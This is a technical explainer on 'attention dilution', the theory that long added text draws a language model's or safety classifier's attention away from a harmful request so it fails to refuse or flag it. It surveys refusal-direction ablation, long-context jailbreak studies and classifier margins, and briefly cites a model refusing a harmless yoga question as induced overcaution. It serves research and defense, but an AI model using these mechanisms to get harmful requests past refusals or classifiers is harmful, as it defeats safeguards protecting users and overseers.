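# Attention dilution: how added text draws a language model's attention away from a harmful request

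## How a model reads a request and decides to refuse

Attention dilution is a proposed explanation for why a language model that refuses a harmful request presented alone will sometimes answer the same request when it appears among pages of other material. Language models take in text through components called attention heads, each of which spreads a fixed total weight over everything it reads. The distractor text (documents, earlier turns of the conversation, the model's own reasoning) takes some of that weight even if it is unrelated to the request, leaving less for the harmful span, the words that state the request. If too little of their meaning gets through, the model may reply as though the input contained no harmful request. Safety classifiers, separate models that label text safe or unsafe, have the same architecture and can fail in the same way.

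### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Most current models follow the transformer design, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and neither of them replaces the vector it receives: it computes something from the vector and adds the result back on. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at token position $i$ as it enters layer $l$, and MLP for the feed-forward block. Then

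$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has its own, which is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it.

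After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the earlier layers build that vector by addition, each logit is also a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with one term for each head and each feed-forward block. We can therefore ask how much a single head contributed to a decision.

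### One attention head

An attention block consists of many heads that work side by side. At each position, a head scores the tokens available to it and brings back a blend of what they hold. For a head at position $t$ the steps are:

1. Multiply the vector at $t$ by a learned matrix $W_Q$. The result is the query $q_t$, roughly a description of what to look for.
2. Multiply the vector at each position $i$ up to and including $t$ by two other learned matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$. This gives each token a key $k_i$, for matching against the query, and a value $v_i$, the content on offer.
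3. Take the dot product of the query with each key and divide by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of these vectors (often 64 or 128). This is the token's score.
4. Put all the scores through the softmax function, which exponentiates each one and divides it by the total. The results are the attention weights.
5. Add up the values in proportion to their weights, multiply by an output matrix $W_O$, and add the result to the residual stream at $t$.

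In one line, and leaving out normalization and positional encoding as *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) does:

$$s_i = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output}_t = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} a_i v_i\Big) W_O$$

Attention divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a range where training barely changes its output.

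The softmax, which turns a head's scores for tokens into weights, is the step that matters for dilution. If a head scores three tokens 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always sum to 1, so raising one token's weight lowers the total weight on the others, and the weights can't all be zero. The attention mass on a stretch of text is the sum of the weights on its tokens.

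Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head does two separable things. Queries and keys determine which tokens it reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. Attention dilution is a claim about which tokens the head reads from. A head could copy very little from the harmful span even if the content there were intact.

### Why the request has to travel

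These models generate text from left to right, so no token may draw on what comes after it. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this with causal masking, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so that its weight is exactly zero. The feed-forward block can't bypass the mask because it processes each position separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that attention heads are the only components of the residual stream that read from positions other than their own.

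Chat software wraps a user's message in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the request to mark the end of the message and the start of the reply. The last of these is the decision token, and the model produces the first word of its answer from the vector at that position. That vector starts as the embedding of a formatting token, so it is initially the same for every request. Attention heads supply all the information about the request that it holds by the final layer.

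Information from the harmful span can reach the decision token through several attention heads. A head in an early layer can copy it to a token in between, and a head in a later layer can copy it from there to the decision token. Dilution is therefore harder to establish than it would be if a single head moved the information directly, because a low attention weight from the decision token to the harmful span does not prove that the information failed to arrive.

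Masking also makes the order of the text matter. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so distractor text can change the vectors at the request's own tokens only if it comes before the request.

### The refusal direction

What does the decision token's vector look like when a model is about to refuse? Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a surprisingly simple answer in 13 open chat models of between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at each of the template tokens after the instruction. Then they averaged the vectors within each group and subtracted:

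$$r_i^{(l)} = \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\big(x_i^{(l)}\big) - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\big(x_i^{(l)}\big)$$

This yields one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position. To choose among them, they tested each candidate on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions. Refusals nearly always open with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so the researchers used the probability of those first tokens to estimate the probability of refusing. They chose the candidate whose removal lowered that estimate most on harmful instructions, provided it met three conditions. Adding it to harmless instructions had to trigger refusal, removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged, and it had to come from the first 80% of the layers, which guards against picking a direction that only encodes the word "I".

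Removal means subtracting from every vector its component along the direction. With $\hat r$ for the direction scaled to length one,

$$x' = x - \hat r \hat r^{\top} x$$

at all layers and all positions, so that the model can never represent that direction at all. Addition is gentler: $x' = x + r$, at all positions but only in the layer that $r$ came from.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. With the direction removed, refusal rates fell sharply and the models wrote the harmful content. With the direction added, they refused harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, asked for the benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removal did not simply break the models, either. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by at most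 1.5 percentage points. (Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, did drop, by 1.0 to 3.5 points.)

The two-way test has since worked on a newer kind of model, one that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, extracted a refusal direction from layer 25 of the 40 layers in Qwen3-14B. Removing it raised compliance with harmful instructions from 11% to 91%. Adding it cut compliance with harmless instructions from 94% to 1%. They also turned the direction into a measuring instrument. The refusal component is the length of the projection of the last input token's vector onto the refusal direction,

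$$R = \langle h_{\text{last}}, \hat r \rangle$$

which puts a single number on how strongly refusal is present before the model has written a word of its reply.

A single direction doesn't fully capture refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. The typical cosine similarity between them was 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle), and several pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing harmless ones. Removing one left other refusal components in place. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole cones of directions that can each mediate refusal. These findings don't invalidate the two-way test, but they do mean that a low refusal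 component is good evidence of a weak refusal signal, not proof that no signal remains.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by examining cases where a model accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the instruction, the vectors for accepted harmful instructions mostly clustered with those for other harmful instructions, but at the last template token they clustered with those for other accepted instructions. So the first position mainly encodes whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse.

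In a causal test, they took harmless instructions and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to which the right answer is "No". Pushing the vectors along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Yes". Pushing them along the refusal direction still tended to produce "No", which is consistent with that direction driving the act of refusing more than the judgment that a request is harmful.

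When the same researchers deleted the template tokens from the prompt, the refusal rate for harmful instructions fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2 7B, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B, and from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3 8B, even though the full request was still in the prompt, unchanged. Apparently, a model can detect that a request is harmful at one token position and still need later positions to produce a refusal.

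### Verdicts in a single token

A safety classifier is usually a language model that its developers have fine-tuned to judge text instead of answering it. It labels a user's prompt, or a prompt together with another model's response, as safe or unsafe. Operators use these classifiers to screen a chat model's inputs and outputs, and researchers use them to score models' answers, as Arditi and colleagues did with Meta's Llama Guard 2.

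The label is itself a next-token prediction. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, a study of classifiers on long inputs, define the decision token as the last real token of the classifier's input, after its template, and read the verdict from the logits there. LlamaGuard3-8B chooses between the words "safe" and "unsafe", PolyGuard-7B between "yes" and "no". The quantity to watch is the margin,

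$$\text{margin} = \ell(\text{unsafe}) - \ell(\text{safe})$$

where $\ell$ is the logit of each answer. If the margin is positive, the classifier flags the text. In a study of dilution the margin does the job that the refusal component does for a chat model, and it is the cleaner of the two measurements, since it compares the two possible verdicts directly and involves no estimated direction.

### The claim in four links

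In both chat models and classifiers, thus, the request sits at one place in the input, the decision happens at another, and attention heads with a limited amount of attention to distribute connect the two. The dilution claim is a chain of four statements about this layout. Each can be tested separately and could be false even if the others are true.

1. The model encodes the harmful request at the request's own tokens. Researchers can check this by reading the vectors there, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues did with short prompts. In a long input the check matters most when distractor text comes before the request, since only then can it alter those vectors.
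2. Attention heads carry that information to the decision token. Some heads must do so, given causal masking, but which ones, and by what route, is a matter for experiment. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that the eight heads contributing most to the refusal direction normally attend to the instruction.
3. Added text lowers the weight those heads give the request. The test is to hold the request fixed, lengthen the rest, and measure the attention mass on the harmful span.
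4. The weaker signal changes the decision. Zhao, Fu and colleagues report that the refusal component of harmful requests shrinks as a model's reasoning grows longer, but two things that fall together need not be cause and effect. A stronger test leaves the text alone, changes only the attention, and looks at whether the verdict moves. It may well not: a classifier that starts with a margin of 6 can lose half of it and still answer "unsafe".

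## Why added text lowers the weight on a fixed passage

Added text lowers the weight on the request partly because an attention head's weights sum to 1. As long as the head scores the old tokens as before, every new token takes some weight away from them. The amount depends on the number of new tokens and on how high the head scores them.

### The mass on a fixed span

Suppose the harmful span has $m$ tokens and the distractor text has $n$. Let the head give every distractor token the score $s$ and every token of the span the score $s + D$, where $D$ is the score gap. After the softmax, the attention mass on the span is

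$$A = \frac{m\,e^{s+D}}{m\,e^{s+D} + n\,e^{s}} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{n}{m}\,e^{-D}}$$

The score $s$ cancels out, so raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the attention weights. Only the gap between the request's scores and the distractor text's scores affects them. The length of the distractor text matters only relative to the length of the request, so a request twice as long keeps the same total weight with twice as much distractor text.

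If a request is 20 tokens long, about one sentence, and each of its tokens has an attention score 4 higher than a distractor token's before the softmax, then each request token gets $e^4$, or about 55, times the weight of a distractor token.

| Distractor tokens ($n$) | Mass on the request at $D = 4$ | Gap needed to keep half the mass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 6.2 |
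| 100,000 | 0.01 | 8.5 |

At 100,000 distractor tokens, the request gets about 1% of the weight, even though the head still scores each request token as far above the distractors as before. Each request token gets 55 times the weight of a distractor token, but there are 5,000 times as many distractor tokens.

The fall is easier to follow in the odds, $A/(1-A) = (m/n)\,e^{D}$. Ten times as much distractor text divides the odds by ten, but this barely changes $A$ while the request holds nearly all the mass. $A$ falls to one half at $n = m e^D$, about 1,090 tokens in this example, and well beyond that length it falls almost in proportion to $1/n$. Added text can therefore have little effect on a head over one range of lengths, then remove most of its mass on the request over the next.

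Real distractor tokens have varying scores, and because the softmax exponentiates them, the high scorers count for much more than the low ones. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $e^{s}$ is larger than $e$ raised to the average score by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. A standard deviation of 2 therefore lowers the request's weight as much as shrinking the gap by 2 would. In a real head, $D$ is better understood as the gap between the request's score and the log of the average of $e^{s}$ than as the gap between the request's score and the average score.

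### The gap has to grow with the logarithm of length

Setting $A$ to one half in the formula gives the condition for keeping half the mass:

$$D = \ln\frac{n}{m}$$

To keep the same share of attention on the passage, the score gap must grow by 2.3 points ($\ln 10$) for every tenfold increase in distractor text. At any length, keeping 90% of the attention takes a gap 2.2 points larger than keeping half. For a single token among $N$, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) estimates that the token's score must be about $\ln N$ above the average of the other scores. This estimate is right if the other scores are equal, but too low if they vary.

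The same condition holds as a bound when the scores aren't assumed to be equal. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if $k$ distractor tokens score within $\Delta$ of a target token, the target's weight cannot exceed $1/(1 + k e^{-\Delta})$, whatever the rest of the input contains. If a fixed fraction of all tokens scores within that distance, $k$ grows with the input and the weight goes to zero. Conversely, in an input of $T$ tokens, a target that scores higher than every other token by at least $\ln\big((T-1)(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$ keeps a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$.

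They also tested Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks in which only the surrounding text grew. The models had to find the single faulty line in a program of 5 to 10,000 lines, and the one error in a bank log of 25 to 500 transactions. Accuracy fell steeply on both tasks as the input grew. We would expect this from the formula, but the fall doesn't by itself show that attention caused it.

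Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, find that a much smaller margin is required when distractor scores are drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Their margin grows as $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which is 4.8 for $\sigma = 1$ and 100,000 distractors, compared with 11.5 for $\ln N$. It is smaller because it only keeps the single highest-scoring distractor from taking too much weight. The other distractors can still together outweigh the passage. Ghaffari and colleagues mention this cumulative failure, but chose to analyze the maximum because it gives a cleaner bound. Their margin is therefore a minimum, and what a head needs is closer to $\ln N$. They also point out that $N$ should count only distractors that score close enough to compete, which may be far fewer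 than the tokens in the input.

The logarithm had turned up earlier in a much smaller setting. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, studied transformers that have to say whether a string of zeros and ones begins with a one. Only the first symbol matters, just as only the request matters to a refusal. They built a model by hand in which a head scores that symbol $c$ points above all others, so that among $n$ positions its weight is

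$$\frac{e^c}{e^c + n - 1}$$

which is the formula above with $m = 1$. They then compared two versions. In the first, the other positions contribute exactly nothing to the output, and the model gives the right answer at every length, but with a confidence that sinks toward a coin toss. (Hahn had proved in 2020 that, in transformers of this general kind, changing one symbol of $n$ can move the output only by an amount of order $1/n$.) In the second version the other positions do contribute something, and once $c$ is no larger than $\ln(n-1)$ their sum can overturn the answer.

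Training therefore widens the gap only as far as the longest string in the training data requires. Small transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained on strings of 10 symbols did barely better than guessing on strings of 1,000. The shorter the training strings, the less weight the trained models put on the first symbol of a long string. Multiplying all scores by $\log n$ solved the problem in this task.

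These are toy models, with one symbol to find and encoders that read the whole string in both directions. Hahn's result also requires that no layer magnify small differences without limit. A version of layer normalization (the step that rescales vectors between blocks) would violate this requirement, but practical implementations add a small constant that limits the magnification. The point about training length still carries over rather well. According to Chen and colleagues, developers train and evaluate safety classifiers almost exclusively on short text. The underlying language models have seen long documents, but the safety training itself would have rewarded a gap wide enough for short ones.

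### Why the gap cannot grow forever

A model could learn to widen the gap in attention scores between the passage and the added text as the input grows, but only up to a point. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that for an ordinary transformer this must fail at some input length.

The first half of the proof concerns one head. Suppose all its scores lie between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum, and call the difference $\delta$. A token gets the largest possible weight if it has the maximum score and all others have the minimum. With $N$ tokens in total, every weight $a_i$ then satisfies

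$$\frac{1}{N}\,e^{-\delta} \;\le\; a_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\,e^{\delta}$$

If $\delta$ stays fixed while $N$ grows, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, including the one on the token that matters. This effect is called dispersion. The gap $D$ described above can't be larger than $\delta$, so the mass on a span of fixed length must go to zero as $N$ grows.

The second half of the argument shows that the scores stay within fixed limits. A model has a finite vocabulary, so only finitely many vectors can enter the first layer. A feed-forward block is a continuous function, so it maps a closed and bounded range to another one. An attention block outputs weighted averages, which can't leave the range of what they average. At every layer, the queries and keys, and therefore their dot products, stay within limits that don't depend on the length of the input.

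The theorem applies only if the set of input vectors is finite, the layers are continuous, the softmax temperature is above zero, and the head attends to the entire input. It doesn't cover heads that attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens, designs that replace the softmax with functions whose outputs need not sum to 1, or designs that give low-scoring tokens zero weight.

The input length needed to guarantee dispersion grows exponentially with $\delta$, the spread of a head's scores. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma models and measured this spread in every head. It ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 in Gemma 2B, with an average of 5.69, and from 0.09 to 32.74 in Gemma 7B, with an average of 5.82. For a head with Gemma 2B's average spread, the inequality caps the weight on any single token in a 100,000-token input at about 0.003, and the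 total weight on a 20-token request at about 0.06. For the head with the widest spread in that model, the cap has no effect until the input passes 2.6 million tokens. For the widest head in Gemma 7B, no existing input is long enough for the cap to have an effect. So although the theorem guarantees dispersion eventually, in the sharpest heads it may occur only at lengths that nobody uses.

An attention head can widen the spread of its scores only by using larger values in its query and key matrices or by receiving longer vectors, and layer normalization limits the vectors' length. Veličković and colleagues warn that forcing the matrix values to grow encourages overfitting and makes the wrong token more likely to get the top score.

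They also observed dispersion in a single attention head trained to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Guessing among the ten possible answers would be right about 10% of the time. These numbers mix two effects, because the items' values were drawn at random between 0 and 1, so a larger set has both more items and more near-ties with the largest one.

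### When a head escapes

*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that the distribution of scores stays the same as the input grows. Under that assumption, the number of top-scoring tokens needed to hold, say, 90% of the attention mass grows in proportion to the length of the input, so a fixed span can't keep its share. The assumption fails, and dilution need not follow, if the scores sharpen with length, if a few fixed positions always keep some of the mass, or if the mix of near and distant sources changes.

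For a head that reads the request, there are three practical ways out.

- **Few distractors.** Below the midpoint $n = m e^D$ the request keeps most of the mass. What counts is how many tokens the head can see and scores anywhere near the request. A head with a window of 500 tokens has at most 500 competitors, however long the input (though it also misses the request entirely if that lies outside the window).
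- **A large gap.** With $D = 10$, a 20-token request keeps about 0.81 of the mass among 100,000 distractor tokens. Spreads wider than 10 do occur in both Gemma models.
- **Weight parked on a sink.** Many heads put a large share of their weight on the first token of the input, almost regardless of what it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) gives a typical share of nearly 0.5 in an input of 160 tokens, about eighty times what an even split would give.

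The sink is an odd sort of protection. Let it score $G$ points above the distractors. It then adds one constant term to the denominator:

$$A = \frac{m\,e^{D}}{m\,e^{D} + n + e^{G}}$$

Let $m = 20$ and $D = 4$ as before, and let the sink weigh as much as 10,000 distractor tokens ($G = 9.2$). Going from 100 to 1,000 distractor tokens then lowers the mass on the request from 0.098 to 0.090, compared with a fall from 0.92 to 0.52 without the sink. When the sink is present, the new tokens take most of their weight from it. At 100,000 distractor tokens, the request gets about 0.01 with or without the sink. The head's attention to the request is stable over the shorter range mainly because it was already low. An average over all heads in a model will include many like this one, and may understate what happens in the few that retrieve information from the request.

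### More competitors, stronger competitors, greater distance

The formula depends only on $n/m$ and $D$, so text added to a fixed request can lower the request's weight by increasing the number of competing tokens or by narrowing the gap. The gap can narrow because the new tokens score higher than the old ones or because the request scores lower, perhaps because it is farther from the decision token.

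Added tokens compete with the harmful span for attention, which is dilution in the strict sense. Chen and colleagues measured this in six safety classifiers by averaging the attention weight from the decision token to the harmful span over all heads and layers. As neutral encyclopedia text lengthened the input from about 250 to about 32,000 words, the weight on the span fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, and the weight on the filler rose. The weight on everything else (the first token, the system prompt, the template) dropped only slightly in most of the models, so the filler's weight came mainly from the harmful text. In a control, they filled the input with copies of the harmful text instead, and the weight on that text was higher at 32,000 words than at 250.

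Making the input 128 times as long thus cut the span's attention weight by a factor of three to five, much less than it would fall in a single head with a small gap. A mixture of heads, some with wide gaps and some with sinks, would produce an average like this, but we can't infer the mixture from the average alone.

**Higher-scoring competitors.** Some text takes far more weight per token than other text. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, hid a passage that answers a question among passages that don't, and varied how closely the other passages resembled it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads with the highest scores on the answer passage scored it about 7 to 10 points above a repeated filler sentence about green grass and blue sky, but only 2 to 3 points above encyclopedia passages on the question's topic. The two gaps differed by 5.83 points on average, so one token of related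 text takes as much weight as about 340 tokens of filler.

With 128,000 distractor tokens, a 125-token answer passage and the midpoints of those two ranges, the formula at the start of this section gives the answer passage a mass of 0.83 if all the distractor text is filler. The mass falls to 0.10 if a tenth of the distractor text is related text, and to 0.01 if all of it is. Most of the drop comes with the first tenth. Accuracy followed the same pattern. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions at this length, the first tenth of related text accounted for 58% of the total loss. Gao and colleagues also found that the difference between the two gaps narrowed from 8.0 to 4.1 points as the share of related text rose from 1% to 90%, so the gap depends on the rest of the input as well as on the head.

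In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) studied attacks that get a chat model to comply with a harmful request by surrounding it with other text. They used 100 harmful requests and four open models. For every head, they divided the attention mass on the request with the added text by the mass on the request alone. In one kind of attack, the added text follows the request and is always 60 tokens long. In Gemma2-9B, the median ratio across heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the start of this attack to about 0.3 at the end. The ratio also tended to fall in the other three models.

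The number of added tokens can't explain this drop, because it didn't change. If the added tokens have a combined exponentiated score of $X$ times that of the original input, the request keeps $1/(1+X)$ of its former mass. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to $X = 0.25$ and a ratio of 0.3 to $X = 2.33$. For the median head, the 60 tokens at the end therefore weighed about nine times as much as the 60 at the beginning, which is equivalent to adding 2.2 to each token's score. Producing the same drop with tokens like those at the beginning would have taken about 560 of them.

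This calculation assumes that the head's query stayed the same. But the decision token comes after the added text and can attend to it, so the text may also have changed the query in a way that lowers the request's score. The request's keys can't have changed, because the request came before the added text. Stronger competition from other tokens and a lower score for the request have the same effect on the request's share of the weight, but they would call for different remedies.

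Hu and colleagues then took finished texts from three kinds of attack and replaced part of each with a placeholder, "x". The more of the attack text they left intact, the less attention the request got, and the more often the model complied. The main weakness of these results is that the medians count every head equally, and most heads may have nothing to do with recognizing a harmful request.

**Greater distance.** Text inserted between the request and the decision token pushes them apart, and most open models encode distance in the score itself. Under rotary position encoding, the model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed $\theta_j$ for each pair $j$. The dot product of a query and a key that are $r$ tokens apart then depends on their positions only through $r$:

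$$s(r) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_j |q_j|\,|k_j| \cos(\varphi_j - r\,\theta_j)$$

Here $|q_j|$ and $|k_j|$ are the lengths of the pairs, and $\varphi_j$ is the angle between them before rotation.

Researchers disagree about whether this makes distant tokens score lower. Su and colleagues, who introduced the encoding in 2021, derived an upper bound on the score that tends to shrink with distance, and presented this decay as an advantage. If the query and the key point the same way in every pair, all the cosines equal 1 at distance zero. As the distance grows, the pairs turn at different speeds and their cosines partly cancel out, so the score falls. Barbero and colleagues objected in 2024 that real queries and keys need not line up like that. For any distance, some choice of the key's angles $\varphi_j$ makes the score peak exactly there, and for random queries and keys the expected score is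 zero at every distance.

The slow pairs also weaken the case for decay. In the original design, the slowest pair rotates by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian per token, so 1,000 tokens change its cosine by less than 1% if it starts out aligned. Distance at this scale barely affects a head that relies on such pairs. The encoding therefore allows decay but doesn't require it, and whether a given head attends less to the request as distance grows depends on what the head learned.

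Existing experiments don't settle how much distance contributes. The control with repeated harmful text says little about it, because some of the copies always sit right beside the decision token. A more suggestive result comes from Gao and colleagues. They kept about 26,000 tokens of related text in the input and removed only unrelated encyclopedia passages, going from 131,000 tokens down to 47,000. If related text really dominates the competition, this should have helped little. Yet accuracy rose about as much as when they removed the related text instead. Perhaps the encyclopedia passages compete much harder than the filler sentence did. Or perhaps length does harm by some other means, and distance is one candidate, since shortening a shuffled input also brings the answer passage closer to the end on average. A cleaner test would add the same text once before the request and once after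 it. Both versions have the same number of competitors, but only the second increases the distance. (The first can alter the request's own vectors, however, so even this comparison needs a check on those.)

### What the head then writes

Once the weights are set, the head's output follows directly. Write $\bar v_H$ for the average of the values on the harmful span and $\bar v_D$ for the average on the distractor text, each weighted by attention. Leaving out the template and any sink, the head adds to the residual stream

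$$\text{output} = \big(A\,\bar v_H + (1 - A)\,\bar v_D\big)\,W_O$$

The request's contribution shrinks in proportion to its attention mass. In the worked example, increasing the distractor text from 100 to 10,000 tokens cuts the request's contribution from 0.92 to 0.10 of full strength and raises the distractor text's share from 0.08 to 0.90.

The effect on the decision depends on what the distractor text contributes. Suppose the head's output pushes the decision token toward refusal by 10 units when the head attends only to the request, and by 0 when it attends only to distractor text. The push then falls from 9.2 at 100 tokens to 1.0 at 10,000, which is weaker but still in the right direction. If the distractor text instead pushes 1 unit the other way, the total is 9.1 at 100 tokens and 0.08 at 10,000. A bias that is negligible in a short input therefore cancels nearly the whole signal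 in a long one. Chiang and Cholak's two hand-built models differ in just this respect. The first stays correct at any length because positions outside the relevant one contribute nothing, while the second can fail because those positions contribute a little.

Bansal and colleagues use the same average to derive a limit on what later tokens can pass along. In any given direction, a head's output can't exceed the target's value times its weight plus the largest distractor value times the remaining weight. They apply this limit to the tokens that a model generates while reasoning. A reasoning token that gave the target very little weight carries very little of its information, so generating more such tokens doesn't recover it.

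The limit is less severe for tokens soon after the request, since they can't attend to later text. For a token 100 positions after the request, at most 100 tokens from the text in between compete with the request for attention, even if 10,000 more follow. If no long text precedes the request, such a token can attend to it with almost no dilution and relay its content to later tokens. The head that reads this relay from the decision token still faces the same competition as any other head, so it needs its own gap.

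Even a weak contribution can affect the model's response. Other heads add to the same vector, and later layers can magnify a small difference. Veličković and colleagues show that the request vanishes from a head's output only when its weight falls below the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

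## How the loss of attention is measured

Researchers measure how added text affects a model's attention to a request by condensing thousands of attention weights into one number. Studies of harmful requests have used four such measures, two of which would not change if dilution were the added text's only effect.

### From an input to a set of weights

The procedure has six steps:

1. Mark the harmful span. This is easy in a constructed test, because the researchers put the request there themselves and can look up its tokens in the final input. Chen and colleagues also mark the filler, and treat everything else as a third span.
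2. Choose the query token, the position whose attention is of interest.
3. Run the model and record the weights from the query token to every earlier token, for each head in each layer.
4. Add up the weights within each span.
5. Average over heads, layers and samples, or keep the heads separate.
6. Repeat with the same kind of request at other lengths. Chen and colleagues use eight, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words, and place the harmful text at five positions between the start and the end.

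Attention weights can be hard to record. Fast attention code such as FlashAttention works through the tokens in blocks and never stores the full table of weights. Slower code stores the table, but the table has an entry for every pair of tokens. At 40,000 tokens that is 1.6 billion entries, or 3.2 gigabytes per head at two bytes per entry. The measurement needs only one row of the table, so researchers can save the chosen token's query and every token's key, then compute the 40,000 weights in that row themselves.

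The choice of query token matters more. In a classifier, the query token is the decision token, since the verdict is computed from the vector at that position. Hu and colleagues likewise use the last input token of a chat model. In reasoning models, thousands of tokens may separate the request from the reply. Zhao, Fu and colleagues measure attention from the last response token back to the prompt. For ten successful attacks, they also map attention from the first tokens of the harmful reply. By then the model has already begun to comply, so low attention to the request could as easily be a result of complying as a cause.

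Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, instead measure at the position just before the first visible token of the answer, because the vector there produces that token. In six Qwen reasoning models, the feed-forward blocks added little refusal signal a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but the signal jumped at the position before the answer. A weak refusal signal in the middle of the reasoning therefore doesn't imply that the model will comply. The same caution applies to the refusal component in Zhao, Fu and colleagues' length experiment, which they measured at the end of the puzzle-solving, before the reasoning deals with the harmful instruction.

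### Attention mass and selectivity

Chen and colleagues' main measure is the attention mass on each span, averaged over the whole model. Write $a_i^{(l,h)}$ for the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives token $i$, and $N$ for the total number of heads. The mass on a span $S$ is

$$A_S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{l,h} \sum_{i \in S} a_i^{(l,h)}$$

The three spans cover the whole input, so their attention masses sum to 1 and any loss on one is matched by a gain elsewhere. Attention mass is therefore the most direct measure of dilution, because it shows both the loss and which text gained the weight. It doesn't show whether that gain came from adding more competing tokens or from narrowing the score gap.

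Selectivity compares the attention per token on the two kinds of text. For a head that puts mass $A_H$ on a harmful span of $m$ tokens and $A_D$ on $n$ tokens of distractor text,

$$\sigma = \frac{A_H / m}{A_D / n}$$

A value of 1 means that the head gives an average token of the harmful span the same weight as an average distractor token, and a value of 55 means that it gives the token of the harmful span 55 times as much weight.

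Selectivity can stay constant while the mass collapses. Chen and colleagues don't derive this, but it follows from the softmax. If every distractor token scores $s$, every harmful token scores $s + D$, and $Z$ is the softmax denominator, then

$$\sigma = \frac{m\,e^{s+D}/(Z m)}{n\,e^{s}/(Z n)} = e^{D}$$

$Z$ and $n$ cancel, so with a gap of 4, selectivity is about 55 at any length, even as the mass on the 20-token request in the earlier example falls from 0.92 to 0.01. When scores vary, $\sigma$ is the average of $e^{s}$ over the harmful span divided by its average over the distractor text, and it stays roughly constant as long as the new text resembles the old.

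The two measures are more useful together. Rearranging the definition gives

$$\frac{A_H}{A_D} = \sigma\,\frac{m}{n}$$

If the left side falls tenfold when the distractor text grows tenfold, selectivity hasn't changed, and the larger number of competing tokens accounts for the whole loss. If it falls further than that, selectivity has dropped too, because either the new text scores higher than the old or the request scores lower.

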